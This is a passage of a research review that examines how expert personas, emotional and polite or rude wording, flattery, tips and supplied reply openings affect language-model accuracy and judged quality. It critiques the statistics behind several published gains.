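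MMLU is large enough to give precise results, but Hu and colleagues scored it in a way that makes the results hard to interpret. They counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next token as its answer, so the model never wrote a reply. Llama's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Loss of knowledge alone would lower accuracy only to about 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, so something else was probably involved, such as a general preference for one letter. The persona for those questions described "a highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" rather than a subject expert.

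For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, every persona tended to raise the ratings in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. R1-Llama-8B averaged 6.73 with the matching expert and 6.75 across all 12 personas. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the added context, which is closer to the extra-computation account than to author inference. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because R1-Qwen-7B showed no overall gain.

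### Roles in open-ended work

People usually give a chatbot a role when they want advice, a plan or a document, so a multiple-choice exam may miss the benefits. Ji, Lee and colleagues tested such requests on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). They took real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, and wrote otherwise identical versions of each request with and without the role. Both versions included the same rules, such as an exact number of sentences or a ban on commas, which a program could check. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

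A model scored the replies against a checklist written for each task without reference to the role. The role raised the score for expert depth in seven of the eight models. On a 100-point scale, the gain was 18 to 20 points for the four Qwen3.5 models, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.4. Llama-3.3-70B gained only 1 point, and the score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 0.2. The gains remained after the researchers controlled for reply length and when judges from other companies rescored a sample. Three people who scored 100 pairs agreed well with the scoring model on expert depth.

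In one case, a user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The ordinary reply described a standard prediction model. When the user added "as a data scientist", the reply addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual treatment, large amounts of fluid, could be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. This suggests that a role can change the substance of a reply as well as its tone.

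The same role made every model worse at following the checkable rules. The share of prompts on which a model obeyed all of them fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 for Llama-3.3-70B, with the others in between. Even after adjustment for the longer replies, the odds of full compliance were about one-eighth as high with a role as without one. Compliance fell most on rules about the reply's content and less on rules about its outer format.

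Ji and colleagues also counted specifics, such as statistics, studies and institutions, that a reply asserted without any basis in the conversation, but they did not check whether these were false. Scores for avoiding them changed little, ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.9, and the average loss disappeared after adjustment for length. A role seems to produce more of these details mainly because it makes answers longer and more elaborate. Of the 321 failures they examined from the largest Qwen model, a third were statistics and a quarter were named organisations or other entities.

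Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off with an older model, GPT-4o mini. They asked it 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With the best-chosen expert role, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The accuracy rating went from 4.05 to 4.01, and the overall average hardly changed. The role helped slightly on requests for advice, where caution and structure are useful, but hurt when someone wanted a concept explained.

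### Why ratings and accuracy differ

When replies are graded against an answer key, a correct answer of 35/36 scores the same with or without an added history of probability theory. A judge can reward the extra material, and on an open question it may be right to do so. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asked for an email requesting a supervisor's comments on a financial report, a task with no factually right or wrong answer. With a writing persona, the model added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list, and the rating rose from 7 to 9.

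Judges also miss errors. If two answers disagree and the judge cannot tell which is correct, it can only judge their presentation, and it will favour the expert's answer for its technical vocabulary and confident detail. A role that makes an answer sound more expert can therefore raise its rating without changing its accuracy, or even while slightly lowering it. This could explain much of the gap between GPT-4's preferences in the first ExpertPrompting study and the 1% gain in accuracy that Vaugrante and colleagues found when they repeated it with an answer key.

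The experiments with answer keys and the experiments with judges also used different tasks, so the grading method may not explain all of the difference in their results. An expert role may improve medical advice without improving answers to multiple-choice physics questions.

### Roles that ask for poor answers

If a model already writes as a competent assistant, author inference predicts that an expert role will help little and that a strong sign of incompetence will hurt much more than the expert role helps. The small effects of expert roles fit the first prediction. Testing the second requires experiments with roles that imply low competence.

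*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) told seven models to answer as a middle-school pupil who was either strong or weak at mathematics. It used 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K and repeated the experiment three times.

| Model | No role | Strong pupil | Weak pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% |
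| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

On average, the strong role raised accuracy by 0.7 points and the weak role lowered it by 12.9. This looks like the predicted asymmetry, but some of the difference arises because a model that already gets 99% right has almost no room to improve. Only two of the models had much room. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3 points with the strong role and lost 28.7 with the weak one, while GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2 and lost 1.7.

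The wording is a bigger problem. The description of the weak pupil included an instruction to "make realistic mistakes" and label each one with a comment. A model that follows this instruction will get questions wrong whether or not it infers anything about the author. Senthil Kumar and colleagues had first tried a single sentence saying that the pupil was above or below average, and the two versions produced identical outputs. The worse answers therefore apparently came from the request for mistakes rather than from the role alone.

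OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, kept its accuracy at 99% even when told to make mistakes. But its manner changed, and a judge rated the contrast between the strong and weak pupils it played at 2.7 out of 3. A model can therefore write like a hesitant, confused pupil and still reach the right answer, which is good evidence that tone and correctness can vary separately.

Designers of teaching software face the same difficulty when they want simulated pupils to make believable errors. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reading test on which real Norwegian pupils averaged 69%. Capable models told to answer like a typical pupil scored almost perfectly, even though the prompt warned that the pupil might be wrong. More capable models imitated the pupils less well. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), three models answered SAT algebra questions under seven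 prompting methods and stayed within 14 percentage points of a perfect score for every type of pupil. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) calls this problem "competence leakage". Examples of errors help where an instruction alone does not. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) reports that models closely matched a requested pattern of strengths and weaknesses only when the prompt combined explicit limits with worked examples.

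A self-published coding experiment suggests the opposite. Across ten models and seven tasks, a prompt about a "junior developer" who was still learning Python lowered code-quality scores by 0.060 from a baseline of 0.778, while the best of the detailed prompts raised them by 0.046. The junior-developer prompt also said not to worry too much about style, which was part of what the score measured. This experiment is weak evidence on its own, and even at face value the drop was only slightly larger than the gain.

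A low-ability role harms answers more than an expert role improves them mainly when the prompt asks for errors or demonstrates them. The author-inference account is consistent with this if a model treats "act like a weak pupil" as a part for a competent Assistant to play, rather than as evidence that a weak pupil is writing. But this exception somewhat weakens the account, because a claim of expertise in a prompt is also an instruction to play a part.

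### Choosing the role for each question

Defenders of expert roles can reply that most of these experiments used the wrong roles. A fixed role for a whole exam will suit some questions badly, and a carefully chosen one might do better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some support for this when they generated experts for each question. Narrow, well-matched experts produced small but significant average gains, while broad and fixed ones produced no significant average gains.

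*Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) looked at which answers a persona changed. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the persona corrected 15.75% of answers and spoiled 13.78%, a net gain of about 2 points. An average effect near zero can therefore hide many changes in both directions. On a task of tracking a coin through a series of flips, the persona corrected 4% and spoiled 18%.

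Their remedy was to have the model answer each question twice, once with a persona written for that question and once with no persona, and then choose the better answer. The model compared the answers in both orders and repeated the comparison if the two verdicts disagreed. Across twelve datasets, this raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 76.2% with no persona to 86.2%. Always using the persona gave 84.7%, so choosing between answers added only 1.5 points of the 10-point gain.

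Most of the rest came from one artificial task, joining the last letters of four words, on which GPT-4 rose from 19.8% without a persona to 92.8% with one. Without this task, GPT-4's average gain from the persona falls from 8.5 points to 2.6. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* reported a similar jump on the task for ChatGPT, from 23.8% to 84.2%, with a method that also places a reply in the dialogue. A model probably doesn't need to be told it is an expert to find the last letter of a word, so the persona may simply have led GPT-4 to spell out the steps. Llama 3 8B fits this explanation, because it already scored 86.4% without a persona and gained nothing from one.

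Choosing between answers has some value. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 76.9% with this method, compared with 70.9% when it took a vote among several answers without a persona and 73.2% when it took a vote with one. Voting used a similar or larger number of runs. But the instructions for choosing told the model to solve the problem itself before comparing the two answers, and that third attempt could improve the result regardless of how the first two were produced. Using the same procedure to choose between two answers produced without a persona would show how much the role contributes.

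One of Kim and colleagues' examples asks how long a shadow a 6-inch-tall ant casts if a 4-inch-tall ant casts a 10-inch shadow. The correct answer is 15 inches. Both with and without the persona, the model began, unprompted, with "A classic problem!" and then proposed using similar triangles. It answered 15 with the persona and 42 without it. A single pair of replies proves little, but here the same opening came before both a right and a wrong answer.

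Other methods also use a persona only some of the time. *Persona Switch*, by Kim, Yang and Jung, chooses between the output with a persona and the output without one at each step, according to the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues trained a switch into the model so that it imitated its own persona answers on the kinds of question where it had preferred them. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's combined score across all tests from 71.8 to 73.5. Much of the gain came from using the persona selectively, since using a matched persona every time gave 72.2. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7% because the switch sent about 94% of those questions to the original model.

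### From the user's instruction to the model's own words

Telling a model that it is an expert affects how it opens its reply, and also affects the rest of the reply directly because the instruction remains in the model's context. Experiments with role prompts measure both effects together, so they cannot isolate the effect of an opening such as "As a physicist".

A role prompt is also a request, so the model may add technical terms and warnings because the user seems to want them. An opening that the model writes itself is not a request, so it could have less influence than an instruction. This is not certain, however, because the rest of the reply has to fit the opening. For example, the base model that improved so much after a forced "Okay" had not been told to do better at mathematics.

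For these reasons, the failure of expert roles to raise accuracy does not prove that openings are useless. But role prompts are not clear evidence that a claim of expertise makes a model more accurate, since putting that claim in the prompt, often in much greater detail, has produced small and unreliable gains. Most of the tests with answer keys used small or older models, but a model that already gets nearly everything right has even less room to improve.

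Experiments with role prompts provide less evidence about praise, because "You are an expert" describes someone who would answer well, whereas "Great question!" describes only the question. Experiments that add encouragement, courtesy or emotion to the user's message are closer to praise in tone, but they need careful controls because mentioning a name or a favourite colour can also change accuracy.

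## Experiments with emotional, polite and praising prompts

Users also try to get better answers by pleading with, encouraging or flattering a chatbot. In the best-known experiment, emotional sentences reportedly more than doubled performance on a set of hard tasks. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it, and later experiments have mostly found small effects.

### Eleven emotional phrases

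In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven phrases to add to the end of a prompt, based on psychological theories about how people respond to social pressure and encouragement. The phrases included statements of high stakes ("This is very important to my career"), demands for care ("You'd better be sure"), and encouragement for the model to believe in its abilities or stay determined. They called the method EmotionPrompt and tested it on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported a relative improvement of 8% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

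Vaugrante and colleagues noticed that these figures came from the best-performing phrase. When they averaged the published results over all eleven phrases, the improvement was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% overall.

The BIG-Bench scores explain the 115% figure. They are scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a human expert gets 100. Li and colleagues started from two sets of prompts, one written by people and the other by an automatic method called APE.

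| Starting prompts | No phrase | Average of eleven phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Written by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best phrase gives a relative gain of 17.3% in the first row and 212.6% in the second, which average to the headline figure of 115%. Most of that average comes from the second row, where the gain is divided by a baseline of 2.39, which is barely better than guessing.

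Vaugrante and colleagues left the APE prompts out of their recalculation. Including them raises the overall gain from emotional phrases to about 3.6%. Even the average phrase more than doubled the score on the APE prompts, but that was a gain of only 2.8 points out of 100, and the models still scored about half what they achieved on ordinary prompts with no phrase. Emotional phrases may help to repair a bad prompt, but they could also do harm on ordinary ones. When the six models attempted Instruction Induction without worked examples, the average phrase lowered accuracy for three of them, including GPT-4 (from 80.8% to 79.0%).

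Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to rate GPT-4's replies to open-ended requests. Ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility were 10.9% higher on average when the prompts included emotional phrases. These ratings reflect people's judgments of quality, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the replies were more accurate.

In a new test of accuracy, Vaugrante and colleagues picked one of the phrases at random for each of their 750 questions. They dropped "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not significant (p = 0.74). The largest improvement for any one model and benchmark, 8.7 points for Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, was not significant either.

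### How choosing the best phrase creates a gain

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever phrase the prompt includes. Its score will still vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If an experimenter tries eleven phrases, the average score will be about 50%, but the highest will typically be about 58%. Reporting only the highest-scoring phrase would show a false gain of 8 points, or 16% in relative terms. With 1,000 questions, the false gain shrinks to about 2.5 points.

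A low baseline makes a relative gain look more impressive. An increase of 2 points is a 4% gain from a baseline of 50 but a 100% gain from a baseline of 2.

The remedy is to choose the phrase using one set of questions and measure its effect on another. In the example, the winning phrase would fall back to about 50% on the new questions, whereas a phrase that really helped would keep its advantage. Picking the best of 162 expert roles after seeing their scores exaggerates the value of roles in the same way.

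### Six emotions on six benchmarks

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested sentences that express the user's own feelings. They had GPT-4o write six short sentences for each question, one each for happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. One happy sentence was "Oh my god, this makes me so freaking happy!" They told GPT-4o not to answer the question or change any of its facts. They then put each sentence before its question and gave both to three main models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The six benchmarks covered school mathematics, mixed reasoning puzzles, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

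Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. Emotional sentences tended to lower accuracy slightly on the common-sense test, and a few emotions lowered it on the reasoning puzzles. Results varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's intentions and reactions, but an emotion that raised one model's accuracy there could lower another's. The user's feelings might reasonably affect a model's answer to a question about feelings, but they are irrelevant to arithmetic.

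The researchers looked more closely at GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and added a fourth model, GPT-OSS. They moved the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question, and they also paraphrased the question for each emotion.

| Model | Original question | Happy sentence first | Happy paraphrase | Surprised paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97% | 95.12% | 93.47% | 88.36% |
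| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 94.90% | 91.97% | 86.96% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.00% | 95.12% | 93.32% | 87.18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93% | 94.15% | 92.65% | 86.66% |

The happy sentence raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.23 points, which is two or three questions out of about 1,300. A score near 95% on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so gains this small could easily be luck. All four models improved, but they answered the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than four independent tests. The largest loss from a sentence placed first was 1.8 points, for GPT-OSS with the angry sentence. Moving the sentence made little difference.

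Paraphrasing lowered scores much more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The surprised paraphrases lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts (6.6 to 7.8 points). This similarity suggests a fault in the paraphrases, such as a missing number or an unclear condition, rather than an effect of surprise. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to paraphrasing more generally, which moves the question further from its original form.

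Stronger emotional wording did not have a much stronger effect. On the medical questions, the researchers compared "I am happy" with "I am very happy" and "I am extremely happy", and did the same for the other emotions. In some cases accuracy fell slightly as the wording got stronger, and in others it stayed flat or recovered.

They also checked whether GPT-4o's rather theatrical sentences had caused the weak results. Four graduate students wrote their own sentences for 250 medical questions, of which 219 had usable answers. Qwen3-14B scored about as well with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's. But with so few questions, the standard error of a score is roughly three points, so this comparison could have detected only a fairly large difference.

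### Choosing an emotion for each question

Zhao and colleagues also tried to exploit any gains on individual questions that these averages might hide. They built EmotionRL, a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of each question and chooses one of the six emotions. To train it, they ran the language model on every training question with all six emotions and recorded a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target weight for emotion *k* was

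$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k - \bar r)}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} \exp(r_j - \bar r)},$$

where *r̄* is the average reward for that question. If two of the six emotions lead to a correct answer, each of those two gets a weight of about 0.29 and each of the others gets 0.11. If all six succeed or all six fail, every weight is one-sixth, and the network learns nothing about which emotion to prefer. On GSM8K, where the models get about 95% of questions right, most training questions probably fall into this group.

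EmotionRL did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks where Zhao and colleagues tested it, and often better. It learns from training questions and chooses the emotion before the model answers a test question, so this result does not have EmotionPrompt's problem. Zhao and colleagues regard the result as their clearest evidence that the differences between emotions are more than noise.

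But the average of six emotions is an easy standard to beat. If happiness did slightly better than the rest on a particular benchmark, a network that learned to choose happiness every time would beat the average without matching emotions to individual questions. Comparing EmotionRL with the single emotion that scored best on the training questions would show whether the matching helps.

There is also no evidence that emotion is what helps. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the same network would do just as well choosing among six neutral sentences, such as "Here is the next question". It might, because small changes in wording can have large effects on individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very hard science questions, 100 times each for every version of the prompt. One version began "Please answer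 the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and on another question it was 63 points higher with the other wording.

These differences mostly cancelled out over the whole test. Meincke and colleagues compared the two wordings for both models under three standards, which counted a question as passed if the model got it right every time, at least 90% of the time or most of the time. Only one of the six comparisons was significant. GPT-4o mini's pass rate by the loosest standard was 6.6 percentage points higher when the prompt began with "Please". Removing an instruction about the format of the answer had a larger effect, lowering the share of questions always answered correctly by 8.6 points for one model and 12.1 for the other.

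A method that could predict which wording suits each question could therefore improve answers even if none of the wordings were emotional. Until someone runs EmotionRL with neutral sentences, its gains support choosing prompts case by case but are only weak evidence that emotional wording helps.

### Politeness and rudeness

The idea that chatbots work better when users insult them comes largely from a very small experiment. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones.

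The gap is two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar ran each version ten times and found the difference statistically significant, but their test compared the runs, not the questions. Repeating the same 50 questions can show that GPT-4o does better on them when the prompt is rude, but it provides very little information about other questions, because a tone that happened to make two borderline answers correct would score higher in run after run.

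The pattern did not hold when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran their 50-question test for a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. It scored lowest, at 80.4%, with neutral prompts, which had ranked in the middle before.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of prefixes with 1,446 questions in six subjects. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with neutral, very polite and very rude prompts, and based their statistics on differences between questions. Of 54 comparisons within single subjects, four were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. All four were in philosophy or law. In three of them, rude prompts lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.2 points. In the fourth, very polite prompts scored 2.1 points lower than neutral ones.

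Pooling the subjects into science and humanities made the effects smaller. The largest was then 1.9 points, for Llama on the humanities, where neutral prompts did better than very rude ones. Three of the 18 pooled comparisons were still significant, when about one would be expected by chance, so rudeness may do slight harm, and the results don't support the advice to be rude. The count is only a rough guide, because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons and each tone appears in more than one comparison.

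Politeness has had larger effects on judged quality. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 replies from five models for clarity, depth, readability and other qualities. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, but the best style depended on the language. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

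### Praising the model

The experiments closest to sycophantic praise are those in which the user flatters the model. In their second paper, Dobariya and Kumar also used 570 questions from MMLU, the exam used in many of the role experiments, and added two extreme tones: a threat to destroy the model, and lavish praise such as "Your wisdom and logic are beyond question."

Flattery had a large effect on one model, lowering the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by 10.35 points. The cause might have been the long, strange introduction rather than the praise. The flattering prefixes were several sentences long, while the neutral prompt had no prefix, and threats of similar length also lowered this model's accuracy, by 6.7 points.

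In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) then tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions with prefixes of similar length, including a neutral one. They told the models to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Neutral, first test | Flattery, first test | Neutral, second test | Flattery, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
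| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 78.1% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 60.5% | 88.3% | 86.8% |

Flash Lite's loss from flattery shrank to 1.4 points, or eight questions, and GPT-5 nano's almost disappeared. Either the written reasoning or the new prefixes could explain this, because the researchers changed both together. Flattery did not raise any model's score by as much as one point in either test.

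Tone changed the length of replies more than their accuracy. In the second test, Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens on average after the neutral prefix, 1,943 after flattery and 2,195 after a polite request, but it was most accurate after the neutral one. Some prefixes also contained instructions about how to answer, so tone alone may not explain the differences. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully.

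### Positive wording and sycophancy

A small experiment suggests that warm prompts may increase both accuracy and flattery. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to prompts for GPT-4o mini. Encouragement written by people raised accuracy on factual questions from 91% to 93%, and joy raised it to 92.6%. Anger and insecurity made almost no difference.

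To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, with and without the emotional sentence, and had GPT-4o mini decide which reply was more positive. In nine of twelve comparisons, it chose the reply to the prompt with joy or encouragement more than half of the time. The highest rate was 73%, for encouragement on mathematics, but encouragement written by people made feedback on poems less positive. More positive feedback is not necessarily sycophantic, since a poem may deserve it.

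The accuracy result is very weak evidence. Even without an emotional sentence, accuracy varied from 89% to 93% between comparisons, which is more than any emotion changed it. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they used one model to write most of the prompts, answer them and judge the answers. If a larger experiment confirmed the pattern, users' friendliness would be another reason to distrust simple counts of praised replies.

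### Tips, and who is speaking

Some users offer the model money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) reports a test of this on ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. The prompts offered tips from $1 to $1,000 "for a perfect response" or said there would be no tip. Varying the amount is a sensible check, because a model that responded to the incentive should presumably respond more to $1,000 than to $1. An informal test of GPT-3.5, using prompts for stories of exactly 200 characters, found no such pattern. Offers of $500 and $100,000 brought the lengths somewhat closer to the target, but $1,000 made the stories longer on average, and most of the differences were not significant.

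In nearly all these experiments, the user writes the added words, so they can act as requests, as role prompts do. Any praise is also for the model, whereas a sycophantic opening praises the user. If models infer an author's ability from the text, a flattering prompt is mainly evidence about the user, while an opening is evidence about whoever is writing the answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that an emotional sentence had about the same small effect at the beginning, middle or end of a mathematics question. They placed the sentence only in the user's message, not at the start of the reply, where the model would have had to continue from it as its own words.

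## Experiments that supply the first words of the reply

Supplying the first words of the reply tests the effect of a model's own framing more directly than role prompts or emotional prompts do, because those change the user's message instead.

### How a supplied opening works

Before a chatbot replies, its software joins the conversation into one text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn starts and ends. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model normally writes everything after it. To supply an opening, the experimenter adds words after that marker and leaves the turn unfinished. Base models have no turns, so the experimenter can write "A:" after the question, followed by the opening.

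Anyone can supply the first words of an open-weight model's reply, because the user controls all the text the model receives. With a closed model, this depends on the provider. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models through a service that offers access to many companies' models. Three of them (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5) did not accept supplied openings. The others did, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. If a model does not accept them, a researcher can only ask for an opening in the prompt and discard the replies that start differently. This adds an instruction to the prompt, and the remaining replies may not be typical.

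### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known supplied opening, "Let's think step by step". They began each answer with this sentence and let the model continue. They then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the number that followed. In the comparison condition, the model had to answer immediately. The main model was text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

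The opening raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. On the harder GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Kojima and colleagues tried 15 other openings on MultiArith, some of them irrelevant or misleading.

| Opening | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7% |
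| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| None | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

"First," did almost as well as the best phrase, although it offers no encouragement and doesn't mention thinking. People use it to begin a list of steps, so the model probably went on to write one. "It's a beautiful day" is about as warm as typical chatbot praise, but accuracy was 4.6 points lower with it than with no opening. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop is only weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

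Some of the gains on other tasks had more to do with the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored only 12.7% without the opening, far worse than guessing. When the researchers replaced the words that asked for the answer with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning and 52.3% with "Let's think step by step". The low original score must have come largely from replies that did not clearly say yes or no.

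The opening also lowered accuracy on one set of common-sense questions, from 68.8% to 64.6%. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models, found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On the MMLU exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or reply contained an equals sign. If the opening worked by making the model sound more thoughtful, it should have helped with more kinds of questions.

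Most of the gain on MultiArith disappeared once chatbots began writing out their working without being asked. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* reports that the June 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 97.3% of the same problems with no special wording, and 95.0% with "Let's think step by step" added after the question.

### "Take a deep breath"

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) automated the search for good openings. One language model proposed phrases, and PaLM 2-L, a base model, answered GSM8K problems with each phrase at the start of its reply. The proposing model then received the best phrases so far, with their scores, and generated eight more. This cycle ran for up to 200 steps and used about 260 training problems. The researchers then measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

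| Opening | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |
| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8% |
| None | 34.0% |

There is no good evidence that telling the model to take a deep breath helped. The winning phrase also tells the model to work step by step, and the model solved only four fewer problems with "Break this down.", which has no calming words. Both scores are probably slightly too high, because for each model that proposed phrases, the researchers reported the phrase that did best on the test problems.

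The meaning of a phrase was a poor guide to its effect. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that phrase with "Let's think step by step", scored 49.4%, lower than either phrase alone.

Some phrases worked well even though they give no hint about how to solve a problem. In one search, PaLM 2-L scored 33.3% on the training problems after "The answer is", 61.3% after "Here you go:" and 75.1% after "Let's do it:". The likely explanation, as with the forced "Okay" in Wang and colleagues' experiment, is that a base model sometimes continues with a bare answer and sometimes with a worked solution, and a few words can determine which.

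These results support the claim that an opening with no information about the answer can greatly improve accuracy, at least in a base model. The range was much narrower for text-bison, a model trained to follow instructions, which scored 56.8% with no added phrase and 68.5% with the best one. However, the researchers put the phrases for text-bison in the question rather than the reply, so post-training may not explain the whole difference.

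### A cheerful reply before the question

The role-play study came closer to the tone of a flattering chatbot. In the first of two rounds of dialogue, the user told ChatGPT that it was an excellent mathematics teacher and that the user was a student. In the supplied reply, ChatGPT began with "That's great to hear!", promised to do its best, and ended with "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" The researchers sampled several replies from ChatGPT, chose this one as the most immersed in the role, and used it for every mathematics question. The user asked the question in the second round, and ChatGPT generated the whole answer without a supplied opening.

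The role and reply together raised accuracy on ten of twelve datasets. This table shows seven of them, including the three tasks where ChatGPT did not normally write out its steps.

| Task | Usually wrote out steps | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With role and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | No | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking coin flips | No | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
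| Tracking swapped objects | No | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| AQuA (algebra) | Yes | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | Yes | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| GSM8K | Yes | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| MultiArith | Yes | 97.3% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The average gain was 41 points on the three tasks where ChatGPT did not usually show its steps, and 3 points on the other nine. The researchers concluded that the role indirectly led ChatGPT to work step by step. In one example, ChatGPT had to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian". Without the role, it answered "saznln". With the role and reply, it listed each name with its last letter and got the correct answer, "sann". But accuracy on AQuA also rose by 10 points, even though ChatGPT already wrote out its steps there, so this explanation doesn't account for all of the gains.

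These gains come from the instruction and the supplied reply together. To separate their effects, the researchers built the dialogue up in stages. On AQuA, the detailed role instruction alone gave 60.2% accuracy. Adding the reply without its last sentence, an enthusiastic one about the wonders of mathematics, gave 61.4%, and including that sentence gave 63.8%. The last increase amounts to six more correct answers out of 254, which could easily be chance.

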